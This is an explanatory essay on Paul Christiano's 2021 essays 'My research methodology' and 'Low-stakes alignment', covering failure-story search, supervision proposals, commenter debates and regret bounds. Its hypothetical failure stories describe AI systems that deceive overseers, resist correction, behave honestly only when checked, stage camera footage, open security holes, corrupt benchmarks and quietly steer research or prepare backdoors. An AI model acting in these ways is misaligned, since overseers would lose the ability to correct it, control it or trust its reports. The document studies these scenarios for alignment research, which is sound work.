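# Paul Christiano's essays "Low-stakes alignment" and "My research methodology"

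## The two essays and the problem they address

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, published the essays *My research methodology* and *Low-stakes alignment* in the spring of 2021. AI alignment is the work of building AI systems that try to do what people want. Both essays discuss how to search for an alignment method that would work even for systems much more capable than the people who train them.

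In *My research methodology*, Christiano proposes doing the first part of the search on paper. A researcher writes down a method for training an AI system, then tries to tell a plausible story in which that method produces a system that deceives people and resists correction. One such story is enough to reject the method, even if it will probably never happen.

*Low-stakes alignment* describes the part of the alignment problem that Christiano wanted to solve first, where a few bad decisions can't do much harm and only a system's average behavior over a long period matters. Christiano argues that the main difficulty left in this case is finding a good objective to train the system on, and that preventing rare disasters can be left for later.

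### Christiano's move from OpenAI to theory

Christiano has a PhD from UC Berkeley in statistical learning theory, the mathematics of learning from examples, and ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI before founding the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). According to the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its output.

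In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session held on 30 April and 1 May 2021, Christiano said the main reason for leaving OpenAI was to work on conceptual and theoretical questions. Christiano would probably have left earlier, but was managing the alignment team because a colleague, Geoffrey Irving, had left. Many of the people Christiano talked with at OpenAI also left at around the same time, which made staying less attractive. Christiano still thought that strong teams working on current models were clearly a good thing, partly because they would have to test and adopt any big new idea from theorists.

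When asked for a belief that few colleagues shared, Christiano said there was about an even chance of finding an algorithm for aligning powerful systems that looks on paper as if it should just work. He said the people around him generally thought this didn't sound likely but that he should by all means try.

Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021 and spent the next months planning and doing theoretical research. *My research methodology* appeared on 22 March, according to the listing under LessWrong's *Research Taste* tag. About five weeks later, on 27 April, Christiano (2021) made ARC public in *Announcing the alignment research center* and reported working on it full-time; he was then its only staff member. *Low-stakes alignment*, which presented his choice of a first problem, followed in the last days of April.

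Christiano later served as technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2026 he returned to ARC as executive director. He has also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, and he still advises the government center. The OpenAI Foundation states that his advisory work excludes all model evaluations and anything that concerns OpenAI.

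### How training works and where it can go wrong

Both essays rely on an understanding of how engineers train an AI system, which neither explains. One example of such a system is an office assistant that answers questions, writes letters and keeps a company's accounts.

The assistant is a neural network, which is a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. Its makers do not write rules for it. They choose a loss, a formula that gives a high number for bad output and a low number for good output, and let an algorithm adjust the weights until the loss is low. The algorithm is gradient descent. The gradient of the loss tells how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight moved slightly, and the algorithm moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

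w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size. The algorithm repeats the step many times. It usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, and engineers call this version stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

No one has a formula for measuring how helpful a letter is, so developers pay people to rate the assistant's output and train a second network to predict those ratings. They then train the assistant with a loss that is low when the predicted rating is high, and the assistant gradually learns to produce whatever earns high ratings.

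One weakness of this procedure is that it lowers the loss only on the training examples. Suppose the raters saw letters and small spreadsheets, and a year later customers let the assistant move money between bank accounts. Researchers call such a change between the inputs in training and the inputs in use a distributional shift. We can't tell from a low loss on letters and spreadsheets whether the assistant will handle bank transfers well.

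Researchers commonly divide the ways training can miss its target into two kinds. Outer alignment is the problem of finding a good objective to train on. Suppose the assistant closes the year's books and the rater, who cannot follow four thousand entries, gives top marks to a report that looks tidy. The objective is at fault here because the loss now favors tidy reports over correct ones. The better the assistant gets at lowering the loss, the more skillfully it will cover up mistakes.

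Inner alignment is the problem of making sure that the trained model pursues the objective even on inputs unlike its training data. Even if raters check every entry during training and never make a mistake, gradient descent may produce either an assistant that always keeps honest books or one that does so only when a check is likely. Both get the same loss, because every training task comes with a check. Their behavior differs only after the developers stop checking.

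The two failures are harder to separate than these examples suggest. LessWrong's *Outer Alignment* entry says that a system can have both at once and that even experienced researchers often cannot tell them apart. Christiano said the two terms are useful for intuition but do not divide the problem cleanly enough for research, which is one reason he wrote the second essay.

Christiano most wants to rule out what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. An accounting assistant would be egregiously misaligned if it knew the books were false, hid this from the auditor and sabotaged the update that would fix it, but not if it merely misread an invoice. Ruling this out is a deliberately modest goal, since an AI can avoid egregious misalignment and still be clumsy, ignorant or mistaken about what its users would like.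 Christiano made the same distinction in a December 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, where he said that a system has intent alignment if it is trying to do what people want, whether or not it succeeds.

The Alignment Research Center expects that modern training techniques would lead to severe misalignment if developers scaled them up to large enough computers and datasets. Christiano told Filan that a misaligned AI is not so different from a bad employee, but that the problem becomes serious when machines do nearly all the important thinking, as if every human had ten bad employees. People could hardly take the work back, because they would have no one else to give it to and the systems could by then stop them. He guessed that the risk of failing at alignment makes the future 10 to 20 percent worse in expectation. He thought failure would by default be slow, with people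 understanding less and less of what is going on, but that a society that pushed back hard might instead face violent conflict.

A safe system that nobody uses would not help with any of this. If the makers of the office assistant restricted it to tasks that a rater can fully check, customers would buy a rival's assistant that does the whole job. Christiano therefore asks that an aligned system be competitive, meaning that it costs only slightly more than the unaligned system it replaces and performs almost as well. The extra cost is usually called the alignment tax. The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* entry credits Christiano with distinguishing two ways of dealing with it. One is to persuade developers to pay the tax, for instance through coordination among them, and the other is to find techniques that reduce it. The two essays take the second approach. In *My research methodology*, a story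 in which a proposal yields an uncompetitive system counts against the proposal just as a story of egregious misalignment does.

### Three proposals for supervising a capable system

Christiano demonstrates the method on three training proposals. The second and third are each meant to fix a weakness in the one before, and all three are meant to get a good training signal from people who understand less than the system they are training.

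The simplest approach is human feedback, in a more ambitious form than the office assistant's ratings. An AI gets input from cameras and acts through motors. One network learns to predict what the cameras will show after any series of actions. People watch these predicted videos and judge how good each future looks, and another network learns to predict their judgments. To act, the AI searches for a plan whose predicted video people would rate highly. Christiano calls this algorithm an unaligned benchmark because it sets the level of performance that an aligned alternative would have to match. Its weakness is that people can judge only what they can see and understand in the video.

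Iterated amplification gives human evaluators AI assistants that point out consequences of a plan the evaluators would have missed. In the standard version, a person answers a hard question by breaking it into easier ones and giving those to copies of the current model. A new model then learns to answer as the person and the copies did together, and copies of the new model help with still harder questions in the next round. Debate is a related method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, on the theory that a person can often recognize the better argument without being able to find the answer alone. Both methods depend on breaking the relevant knowledge into pieces that an assistant or a debater can present to a person. Christiano's failure story concerns knowledge that can't be broken down this way.

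Imitative generalization, which the researcher Beth Barnes had described in a post of 10 January 2021, changes what the training searches for. Ordinary gradient descent looks through a space of networks that no one can read and picks one that predicts the data well. Imitative generalization looks for an account of the world that a person can understand, perhaps with AI help, and asks two things of it: the person must find it plausible, and the person must be able to predict the data with it. Written as a formula, the search is for the account z that maximizes

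log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

where P(z) is the probability that the person gives to the account before seeing the data, and each further term measures how well the person, using z, predicts an outcome yᵢ from an input xᵢ. In the camera example the data are the video's pixels. Christiano's hope was that someone who holds an account good enough to predict the pixels could also use it to work out whether an intruder has tampered with the camera. The description is loose, and Christiano treats it as a whole family of algorithms that differ in how they represent z and search for it. His objection to the family is that the best-scoring account may leave out the very facts people need.

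These proposals match much of Christiano's own research history. When asked in the 2021 session which work he was most proud of, he named two candidates. The first was making learning from human feedback practical and getting people at OpenAI excited about it. The second was a line of theory that included iterated amplification, gave him a clear picture of its limits, and led to the project he had just begun.

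### Why the method called for a narrower problem

Researchers can reject a proposal because of a single story only if they agree on which stories count. That agreement is hard to reach when they are considering the full alignment problem. Suppose someone proposes a better way of rating the office assistant's bookkeeping. A critic can answer that the assistant might keep perfect books for three years and then empty every account in one afternoon. The story is plausible and defeats the proposal, but it would equally defeat any other way of rating bookkeeping, so it doesn't help researchers choose between them. In *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano observed that people easily dismiss every idea in alignment because none handles the whole problem at once.

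Limiting the task to outer alignment does not fix this, because the term does not specify how good the objective has to be, or on which inputs. Christiano worried that with such a vague target he would end up assuming that any model with a good objective generalizes correctly. That assumption would hide a central question, which is how a model that learned from tasks people can check will behave on tasks they cannot. The office assistant's raters can verify a ten-line spreadsheet. Whether honesty there carries over to the four thousand entries depends on both the objective and how the model generalizes, and Christiano did not think the two could be separated.

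The low-stakes setting is instead defined by the situation in which the system works. The makers keep collecting data and retraining the assistant, and a few decisions made between retrainings cannot do serious damage. Christiano also stated this condition formally, as a limit on the total value the system may lose compared with an aligned one. The condition rules out the critic's story about the emptied accounts, in which serious damage happens in an afternoon. The story about the tidy, false report is still possible. Retraining does not fix that fault, because the new ratings come from people who still cannot follow the entries.

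The failures that still count are therefore those in which people approve of something they do not understand, which is where human feedback, amplification and imitative generalization differ. Christiano wrote that theoretical work, and his own methodology in particular, is much easier when one can evaluate a proposed solution cleanly, and he offered the low-stakes case as a problem precise enough for that. He did not yet quite know how to state the problem for the other part, rare and irreversible catastrophes.

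## The search for failure stories and the objections to it

Most techniques against egregious misalignment depend on facts nobody knows yet, such as what neural networks learn, how they generalize and how they change with size. Christiano wants a competitive method that works however those facts turn out. He calls this solving the problem in the worst case.

### The procedure

The search starts from an unaligned benchmark, such as the system that picks plans by how people rate predicted videos. In *My research methodology*, Christiano says that he always has several algorithms and several failure stories in mind, and that his next move depends on where they stand. Put in order, the moves are roughly these:

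1. Propose an algorithm, or a family of algorithms, and look for a story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned system or an uncompetitive one.
2. If no story comes to mind, describe the algorithm in more detail, since it is easier to find fault with something concrete.
3. If a story does come to mind, add detail to the story until it either contradicts itself (or something known about the world) or keeps making sense.
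4. If the story keeps making sense, look for an algorithm that handles it.
5. If every algorithm looks doomed and no new idea turns up, go back to the stories and examine them harder. This may expose a contradiction. It may also suggest an explicit assumption about the world that would make alignment possible, and the researcher can then discard the stories that violate it.

Christiano's example of such an assumption is the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly the idea that people with aligned AI can copy whatever an unaligned AI might do to gain influence.

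Christiano counts two outcomes as success. One is a precise algorithm for which nobody can tell a failure story, and which researchers should then build and test. The other is a general account of why alignment might be impossible, drawn from the failure stories found for particular algorithms. It would at least show what any working method has to assume. One commenter compared this to computer scientist Nancy Lynch's advice to alternate between trying to prove a task impossible and trying to find an algorithm for it, because the task may turn out to be possible.

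### Three failure stories

Christiano's failure story for human feedback begins with a video-predicting network that has a better model of the world than the people who watch its videos. Some plans gain influence in ways that the network can easily predict but the viewers can't see. With enough influence, the AI can control what the cameras show, and a staged scene can look better than any real future. The AI searches for the plan that people would rate highest, so it chooses one that gathers resources and stages the scene.

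Christiano tests the story by adding detail. The AI might be designing a computing cluster. It changes some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole, sends an innocent-looking email that brings in an outside attacker, and corrupts the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance. Christiano thought something like this was pretty likely eventually but far from certain. He only needed a story that didn't contradict what he knew about the world.

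A commenter offered a version that is easier to picture, in which dim goblins train a human-level AI to assemble furniture. The goblins forget about objects they can't see. The AI switches off its cameras, drags in finished furniture from the office next door and collects the reward for building it.

Iterated amplification is meant to help here, because AI assistants could point out what the viewers miss. Christiano's story against it concerns facts that no camera shows. Gradient descent finds a model of the world that predicts the videos well, and the same model also predicts off-screen events, such as what code is running on a computer. These predictions are valuable and irreplaceable. But finding the model took far more computation than the trained AI can do when it answers a question, and the intermediate results are too numerous and complex for its weights to hold, so there is no obvious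 way to split the work of finding the model into pieces for an assistant or a debater. The developers' system is uncompetitive if they refuse to use the model, but if they use it, the AI may find a plan in which off-screen computers hack the cameras, and the people judging the plan cannot tell.

Imitative generalization tries to get at those facts by searching for an account of the world that a person can understand and use. Christiano imagines an AI that describes the world in atoms and predicts human behavior by simulating them. It can read the training data directly off the atoms of the simulated computer that stores it. Any account z that lets a person predict the data must then include the atoms. Suppose someone adds a higher-level fact h, for instance which arrangements of atoms count as an intruder. The data terms in the score stay the same, because the atoms already predicted every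 pixel. The prior term changes from log P(z) to

log P(z) + log P(h | z)

and the added term is zero or negative, since no probability exceeds one. If the person gives h a probability of one in eight, the account loses three bits and gains nothing. The best-scoring account leaves h out, and the person who holds it can predict the video without knowing whether anyone broke in.

This story turned out to be inconsistent because the simulated world contains the computer that runs the simulation, and a computer cannot simulate itself and its surroundings in full atomic detail. Christiano repaired the story by dropping the assumption of atomic detail. The AI now has to model some parts of the world roughly, at a high level, but its rough concepts may still be lower-level than human ones, or alien to humans. Again, including the translation into human terms does not improve the score. Christiano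 concluded that this could probably happen, so he went back to improving or replacing imitative generalization.

One reader asked why the people involved wouldn't notice that they couldn't answer the questions they cared about and order a new search. They might, but the new search would need a different score, and finding one is the problem the story raises.

A commenter called Ofer proposed a failure story that applies to every competitive scheme that relies on helper models. If no model is both capable enough to help build or check safe systems and simple enough for people to check unaided, developers will at some point train a misaligned helper with no way to catch it. Ofer compared this to evolution, which went from the first mammal, too simple to help, to humans, too complex to check, perhaps without producing any creature that met both conditions. The story is incomplete as a general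 account of impossibility, because it assumes that no suitable model exists and supports this only with the analogy.

### The logical form of the search

Another commenter wrote Christiano's goal as a logical statement: there is an alignment proposal such that, for all plausible worlds, the proposal is safe in that world. In symbols this is

∃x ∀y P(x, y)

where x is a proposal, y is a plausible world and P(x, y) means that x is safe in y. Computer scientists often handle such statements with counterexamples. They pick an x and look for a single y that breaks it. They put that y on a list, find a new x that works for everything on the list, and look for a y that breaks the new x. The advantage is that they never have to deal with "there is" and "for all" at the same time, since the list is finite and they can check each item on it.

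Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis uses this loop to write programs. Suppose we want a program that returns the larger of two numbers. The synthesizer first tries "return the first number", and a checker finds that this fails on the pair 1 and 2. "Return the second number" works for that pair but fails on 2 and 1. A program that compares the numbers and returns the larger one works for both pairs, and the checker finds no pair that breaks it.

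Unlike a checker, which can sometimes prove that no counterexample is left, Christiano can only report that nobody has thought of one. A commenter made a related objection to his claim that the method allows fast progress, arguing that ruling out every plausible story probably requires understanding how the algorithm really behaves, and that a method that works on toy cases may fail on practical ones. Christiano replied that researchers can move fast until they have an algorithm that handles all the toy cases and for which failure stories are hard to find, and that they were a long way from that point. He suspected that such an algorithm would have the right basic shape, but left open how close it would be to one that really works. His reply answers the objection for the early stages, when a single story is enough to discard a bad idea. For the last stage, he suggested doing the reverse and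 trying to explain why no failure story is possible.

### Reasons for working on paper, and what is left to experiment

Christiano admits that requiring a method to work in the worst case sets a much higher bar and may make the task impossible. He gives three reasons why this approach could still be easier. Thinking of one failure story often takes less time than finding out how an algorithm behaves in practice. Researchers can study simple or extreme cases, since a worst-case method has to work there too. And they don't need to forecast what AI will look like or how quickly it will arrive, because they have already considered a wide range of possibilities.

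Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, an estimate he said came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". Ten years earlier he would have given a much lower number, and he felt he had made a lot of progress since. He argued that people in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or come to understand why they can't. Modern machine learning also relies on simple algorithms that look good on paper and work at scale, so an alignment method might do the same. These are mostly analogies, and he listed feasibility among his biggest concerns about the method.

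Even with an algorithm that looks good on paper, researchers would have most of the work left to do. They might show in theory that aligned training takes more resources by a bounded factor, but only through experiments could they learn whether that factor is 1.01 or 101, which matters a great deal. They would also have to measure how easily models learn certain tasks, such as modeling human preferences. At best, Christiano expected convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a failure story, not a proof of safety. He thought the applied work would eventually exceed the theoretical work by orders of magnitude.

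Christiano also gave about even odds that no big theoretical insight was coming and only empirical work would matter, which is one reason he wanted theoretical and empirical work to proceed in parallel. When the commenter Wei Dai asked what else he would do before letting such an algorithm become superintelligent, he listed proofs of key properties, tests on inputs chosen to provoke failure, and training runs made as bad as possible while still meeting the conditions of the safety argument.

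### Is egregious misalignment strange?

The essay originally described egregious misalignment as "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode" that developers should be able to avoid whatever the empirical facts. Two commenters objected. One found such misalignment entirely natural, perhaps because an AI with almost any goal has reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off (convergent instrumental goals). The other called it the default result of optimizing for almost anything. This commenter warned that newcomers would think a developer has to add special code to get a deceptive system, when nobody could sketch code that reliably avoids one.

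Christiano stood by his claim but reworded the sentence because two people had found it misleading. He no longer calls egregious misalignment extreme or strange in the essay, but he still says that avoiding it should be possible however the empirical facts turn out. He explained his intuition with the example of a computer that unzips a malicious file and starts sending every keystroke to a stranger. Insecure software is in one sense the default, but we expect careful programmers to be able to prevent this failure however the facts about compression turn out.

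He did not accept that attempts to build useful AI must produce misalignment by default just because optimizing for almost anything does. Another commenter made the same point with bridges. Most possible designs would collapse, but anyone who bet against real bridges would lose money. Someone replied that engineers know how to design a bridge that stands, but nobody yet knows how to do the equivalent for AI.

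Christiano used the bridge comparison differently. If someone asked him for a bridge that stays up in the worst case, he would first ask why that should be possible, since some load will always be too heavy. Misalignment seemed to him more like a programming mistake, where the system starts searching for ways to kill its maker because the maker did something avoidable. Much of his hope for a worst-case solution rests on this intuition. The commenters gave reasons to doubt it but did not show that it was wrong.

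Christiano guessed that new alignment techniques might remove 25–50% of the total risk. But he was generally optimistic, and disagreed with the commenter who had called misalignment the default, more because he believed improvised measures would probably work long enough for early AI systems to change the situation completely.

### Who decides what is plausible?

The method depends on a judgment about which stories to take seriously. A commenter tried to locate Christiano's standard on a scale of five approaches to alignment:

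| Approach | When its followers are satisfied |
| --- | --- |
| Naive | They can tell a story about how the scheme works |
| Typical-case | They have searched hard for failures, and failure does not seem the most likely outcome |
| Worst-case | They have searched hard and can't think of a plausible failure |
| Ordinary paranoia | They have searched hard and can't think of a logically and physically possible failure |
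| Security mindset | They also have a written argument for safety with concrete premises, each very likely to be true |

The commenter expected many AI labs to stop at the naive approach and the better ones at the typical case. To the commenter, Christiano's method seemed to be the worst-case approach, but it would turn into ordinary paranoia if he accepted very loose failure stories and into the typical case if he was strict. Christiano saw no need for a firm line between worst-case work and ordinary paranoia. He expected the most plausible remaining failure to become less plausible over time, until it was obviously not worth worrying about. He regarded the written argument as a later stage of the same work, when experiments would increasingly replace theory.

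Rohin Shah, who summarized the essay for the Alignment Newsletter, liked the approach but doubted that he could use it. His basic worry about AI is that developers cannot fully control what patterns of thought a model learns or how those patterns work in new circumstances, and he thought he could raise this worry against any proposal. In his template for a failure story, developers train a model without considering some circumstance, the model learns a rule of thumb that works everywhere else, and the rule causes a disaster when that circumstance occurs. This seemed to meet Christiano's definition of a plausible story.

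Christiano said he starts from a story like this and asks why the rule leads the model to kill people in that case. He tries to say what kind of model the training produced and why it behaved well on the training data. Then he attacks the story, for instance by arguing that some other model would have scored better or been easier to learn. He agreed that deciding when to stop takes discretion. A vague story is too easy to tell, and nobody can specify a billion parameters one at a time, so he adds a limited number of details and accepts the story if it is still plausible. Shah answered that they did not disagree, but that he could not yet reproduce Christiano's intuitions.

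The history of iterated amplification supports Shah's concern. Shah recalled that people had raised a hard case years earlier, translation by people who know only one of the two languages, and asked why the objection had since become strong enough to make Christiano look for a new algorithm. Christiano replied that he could probably always have told some story about how amplification might fail, but until mid-2017 he thought something like it might work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he thought it needed more fundamental additions. He said it had been less clear to him earlier what a safe system required, and that there is no clean line between changing an algorithm and replacing it. One failure story is therefore enough to show that a proposal is incomplete, but a researcher still has to judge whether to repair it or give it up.

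### The comparison with cryptography

Theoretical computer scientists also design for the worst case, but their worst case is usually something exact, such as a particular graph on which an algorithm runs slowly. Christiano concedes that this is a real difference, because nobody can specify a story about the world completely, but he thinks it is mostly one of degree. Theorists often begin with a vague hard case too, such as a graph with two dense clusters and two edges between them, and seldom write out every vertex. Early cryptographers told stories about how someone might learn a secret, and gradually arrived at definitions such as semantic security, which requires that an encrypted message give an eavesdropper no useful information about its contents.

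Wei Dai said the comparison had led to more pessimism on Wei Dai's part, asked why it hadn't done the same for Christiano, and cited systems that had security proofs but turned out to be vulnerable. Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe possible attacks on a practical system before anyone builds it, and that the main problem is that people don't care enough about security to act on them. As a test, he skimmed a paper analyzing the security of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, and guessed that people already knew of an important weakness in the proof. He also questioned how close the comparison was, since a cryptographer faces an existing adversary and alignment researchers are trying not to create one.

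Christiano said that he might become more pessimistic if he saw concrete cases in which careful analysts had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways. Attacks that experts had looked for and missed would count heavily against his method, because they would mean that a strategy with no known failure story could still fail. Weaknesses that experts knew about and ignored would not count against it, since the method consists of looking for weaknesses.

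### Remote dangers and contorted solutions

Many readers complained that no real network would learn anything like "simulate physics at a low level". Christiano answered that powerful models will probably include steps that resemble logical deduction or physical modeling. He added that he had seen no alignment scheme that works because a model is complicated, and that a scheme that fails for simple thinking will probably fail for complex thinking too. But the Alignment Research Center has acknowledged that the method may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models.

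The researcher Abram Demski defended a more flexible version of the method in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. The title uses ARC's later names for the two roles: the builder proposes a strategy, and the breaker looks for a case in which it fails. Demski treats the two as partners who guard against different errors, and warns readers not to mistake the breaker's examples for predictions. A breaker who describes an AI seizing control of its own reward signal means only that the training signal cannot rule this out.

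In Demski's version, the players can also weigh probabilities. Suppose the builder's argument requires at least one of several coins to land heads. With ten coins, the chance that all land tails is about one in a thousand, which may be too high when the stakes are extreme, but with billions of coins the chance is small enough to ignore.

The commenter TurnTrout objected that the game leads researchers to plan around one speculative danger after another, until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". TurnTrout's example was a network that first learns by prediction and imitation and then gets a reward for approaching a diamond. The danger is that it comes to pursue the reward itself. TurnTrout conjectured that such a network would not start with a detailed model of its own training, so the early updates would attach to the idea of a diamond and crowd out the other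 motive. The conjecture might be wrong, but researchers could investigate when it holds. TurnTrout said they instead tend to conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning won't work and turn to something much more complicated.

Demski replied that a builder is free to answer a counterexample with this kind of argument, or to test the assumption. Demski also said that researchers who get stuck should return to ideas they had set aside. TurnTrout accepted this and said that the criticism applied to the game as TurnTrout had seen people play it. The exchange does not change the rules, but it shows a risk in Christiano's stricter version, where an unlikely story is enough to reject a method that might have worked in practice.

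They still disagreed about how much experiments can settle. Demski doubted that observations of current systems would carry over to far more capable ones, and suggested that a large enough network might by chance already contain a part that models the training process. Training would then have to favor the diamond over that part. TurnTrout expected early training to favor simpler features, and objected that Demski's argument, if sound, would rule out every loss function.

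## Low-stakes decisions as a separate problem

An AI office assistant is in Christiano's low-stakes setting if it writes thousands of routine letters and a bad one can be fixed with an apology, but not if it can send the company's savings abroad in one transfer. The low-stakes condition also applies to all the world's AI systems together. They must be unable to corrupt the training process quickly or take control of resources from people, so that if they try, developers have time to retrain them before the damage is permanent.

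### The formal goal

Suppose an AI makes T decisions one after another, and y[t] is its output at decision t. Christiano defines U[t](y) as the expected utility, or total value, if the AI outputs y at decision t and then behaves as an aligned model would at every later decision. This separates the effect of one decision from the effects of later mistakes. Two more numbers describe the situation:

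- ρ is the most that one decision can matter, an upper bound on U[t](y) − U[t](y′) for any two outputs y and y′.
- k is the latency. Developers can train the AI on all data up to decision t before it has to make decision t + k.

The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would achieve, where the O means that we ignore constant factors. The product ρk is roughly the damage the AI can do before anyone retrains it. Here are some values, with the constant set to one:

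| Cost of one decision (ρ) | Latency (k) | Decisions (T) | Units at stake | Bound on the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000,000 |

In the first row the AI can lose at most 1 percent of the value at stake. In the second it runs for less time and can lose up to 10 percent, because the bound grows more slowly than the number of decisions. The bound is uninformative in the last two rows, because it is at least as large as the total value at stake. In the third row retraining comes too late, and in the fourth a single decision can lose all 1,000,000 units. If each decision puts ρ units at stake, the bound is useful only once T is larger than k².

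### Why a perfect objective would be enough

Suppose developers had a perfect objective, meaning they could compute U[t](y) exactly. Christiano argues that ordinary training would then reach the goal if it continued while the AI was in use. He works through the case k = 1 and expects longer latencies to be basically the same.

Write y\*[t] for the output of an aligned model at decision t, and count decisions from 0. If every decision is aligned, the utility is U[0](y\*[0]). The utility we actually get is U[T](y[T]), because no decisions remain after the last one. The regret is the difference:

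U[0](y\*[0]) − U[T](y[T])

The next step is the equation

U[t+1](y\*[t+1]) = U[t](y[t])

Both sides describe the same course of events, in which the AI does what it really did up to decision t and is aligned from then on. We can therefore write the regret as a sum over all decisions:

Σ (U[t](y\*[t]) − U[t](y[t]))

The second part of each term cancels the first part of the next, leaving only the first part of the first term and the second part of the last. For example, suppose perfect behavior is worth 100 units and the AI makes three decisions. The first wastes 2 units, so the best we can still get is 98. The second is as good as an aligned model's and wastes nothing. The third wastes 1, so we end with 97. The losses of 2, 0 and 1 add up to the total loss of 3.

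Each term compares what the current model did with what an aligned model would have done in the same situation. Developers can train on this comparison by scoring each output by its utility, or by an estimate that is right on average, and using gradient descent to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This is online reinforcement learning, where "online" means that examples arrive one at a time while the system is working.

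For convex losses, which have a single valley, mathematicians can bound the regret of gradient descent. If D is the distance from the starting weights to the best weights, G the largest gradient and η the step size, the regret is at most

D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

The first term comes from learning slowly and the second from overreacting to single examples. Choosing η = D/(G√T) makes them equal, and their sum is DG√T. The result holds for any sequence of examples, including one that changes halfway through, which is why Christiano thinks distributional shift stops being a separate problem. The system may do badly on new inputs until it adapts, but in a low-stakes setting those mistakes do little harm.

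Christiano's factor of k is larger than necessary for convex losses. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) derives an optimal guarantee proportional to √(τT) for a constant delay τ, which would lower the bound in the first row of the table from 10,000 to about 3,000. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) obtains a bound of roughly √(T + d), where d is the sum of all the delays. A few very late corrections therefore hardly change the bound, as long as most arrive promptly.

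### Why Christiano starts here

Researchers who solve an easier version of a problem have made progress, and if they get stuck, they would have got stuck on the full problem too and now have a simpler one to work on. This would also be true of other subproblems, so Christiano gives reasons for preferring the low-stakes problem to the prevention of catastrophes. He could state it precisely. He also expected a good objective to resemble the specification that researchers need when they train a model on inputs chosen to make it fail, or try to verify its behavior. Finally, he thought that defining a good objective probably requires finding out what the model knows. A model that plans to betray its users in some sense knows about the plan, so a method for finding out what it knows might also help against treachery.

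If Christiano had worked on a vaguer notion of outer alignment, he might also have been tempted to assume that models try to get a low training loss. He feared this would have led him to rely on rewarding models for very long-term predictions, an approach he considered basically a dead end.

Rohin Shah, who summarized this essay for the Alignment Newsletter, suggested that researchers could get an equally clean problem by assuming that the AI is trying to optimize the true reward. Christiano asked what that would mean when there are several reasonable ways to extend the reward seen in training to a new situation. He was also wary of assuming that the AI behaves optimally, because this would ignore how much data it needs and permit schemes such as arbitrarily large debates.

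They came to agree that a better reason to like the low-stakes assumption is that it concerns the environment and not the AI. A researcher can't make a bad proposal work by assuming that the trained system has convenient properties, and the assumption doesn't protect a training method that itself creates high stakes. Christiano admitted that a loophole remains because U depends on the training procedure.

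### Harm in small pieces

A situation can be unsafe even when each decision is low-stakes. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change to infrastructure or government must happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. Things can still get worse step by step if people cannot understand what the AI is doing, and retraining on their feedback doesn't help when they approve of every step.

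Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, describes a more concrete version in the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (2025). In the example, a model advises researchers on many questions. Every answer looks reasonable, and may be, but the model steadily steers people away from one line of research or prepares a codebase for a later backdoor.

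The mathematics gives the same warning. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, extend Christiano's bound to a system that still makes mistakes in a fraction ε′ of cases when it has learned its training objective well:

O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

With ρ = 1, k = 10 and an error rate of 1 percent, both terms equal 10,000 after a million decisions. After a hundred million, the first term is 100,000 and the second is 1,000,000. The average loss from adapting to new inputs shrinks over time, unlike the average loss from a faulty objective. This difference is the best argument for Christiano's choice of problem. It also supports a commenter's remark that the setting removes less of the generalization problem than it seems to, because the training signal has to be right about every new kind of input.

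### Where the derivation is weak

Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the bound for gradient descent does not apply to them. Christiano acknowledges this but argues that if gradient descent misses the best solution, both the aligned and the unaligned model perform worse, and we want low regret relative to the best model that training can find. Any competitive alignment method already needs an argument for why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and he thinks this argument is basically what the regret bound requires.

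A commenter objected that the best learnable model may be the wrong comparison, since people could have used another kind of system or done the work themselves. This objection seems right about whether to deploy the AI at all, but it doesn't affect the narrower claim that alignment adds no large extra loss.

Some theory supports Christiano's position. *Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control* (2021) contains a regret bound for online gradient descent on deep networks, but the proof restricts the weights to a small region around their starting values, and that region shrinks as the network gets wider.

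Christiano also wrote that the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with the theory and that he would change his mind if other experiments were not. Some later experiments are evidence against it. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) reports that networks trained on thousands of image-recognition tasks in sequence could lose much of their ability to learn. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same problem in an agent that played a repeating sequence of Atari games and got worse on later visits to the same game. A network that has lost this ability would not adapt to new inputs as the argument requires.

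The damage may be avoidable. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that raising the learning rate again can restore much of the lost ability. Developers could also train a fresh network, though that would cost more. Continual retraining still poses an engineering problem, but the evidence does not show that the low-stakes goal is unachievable.

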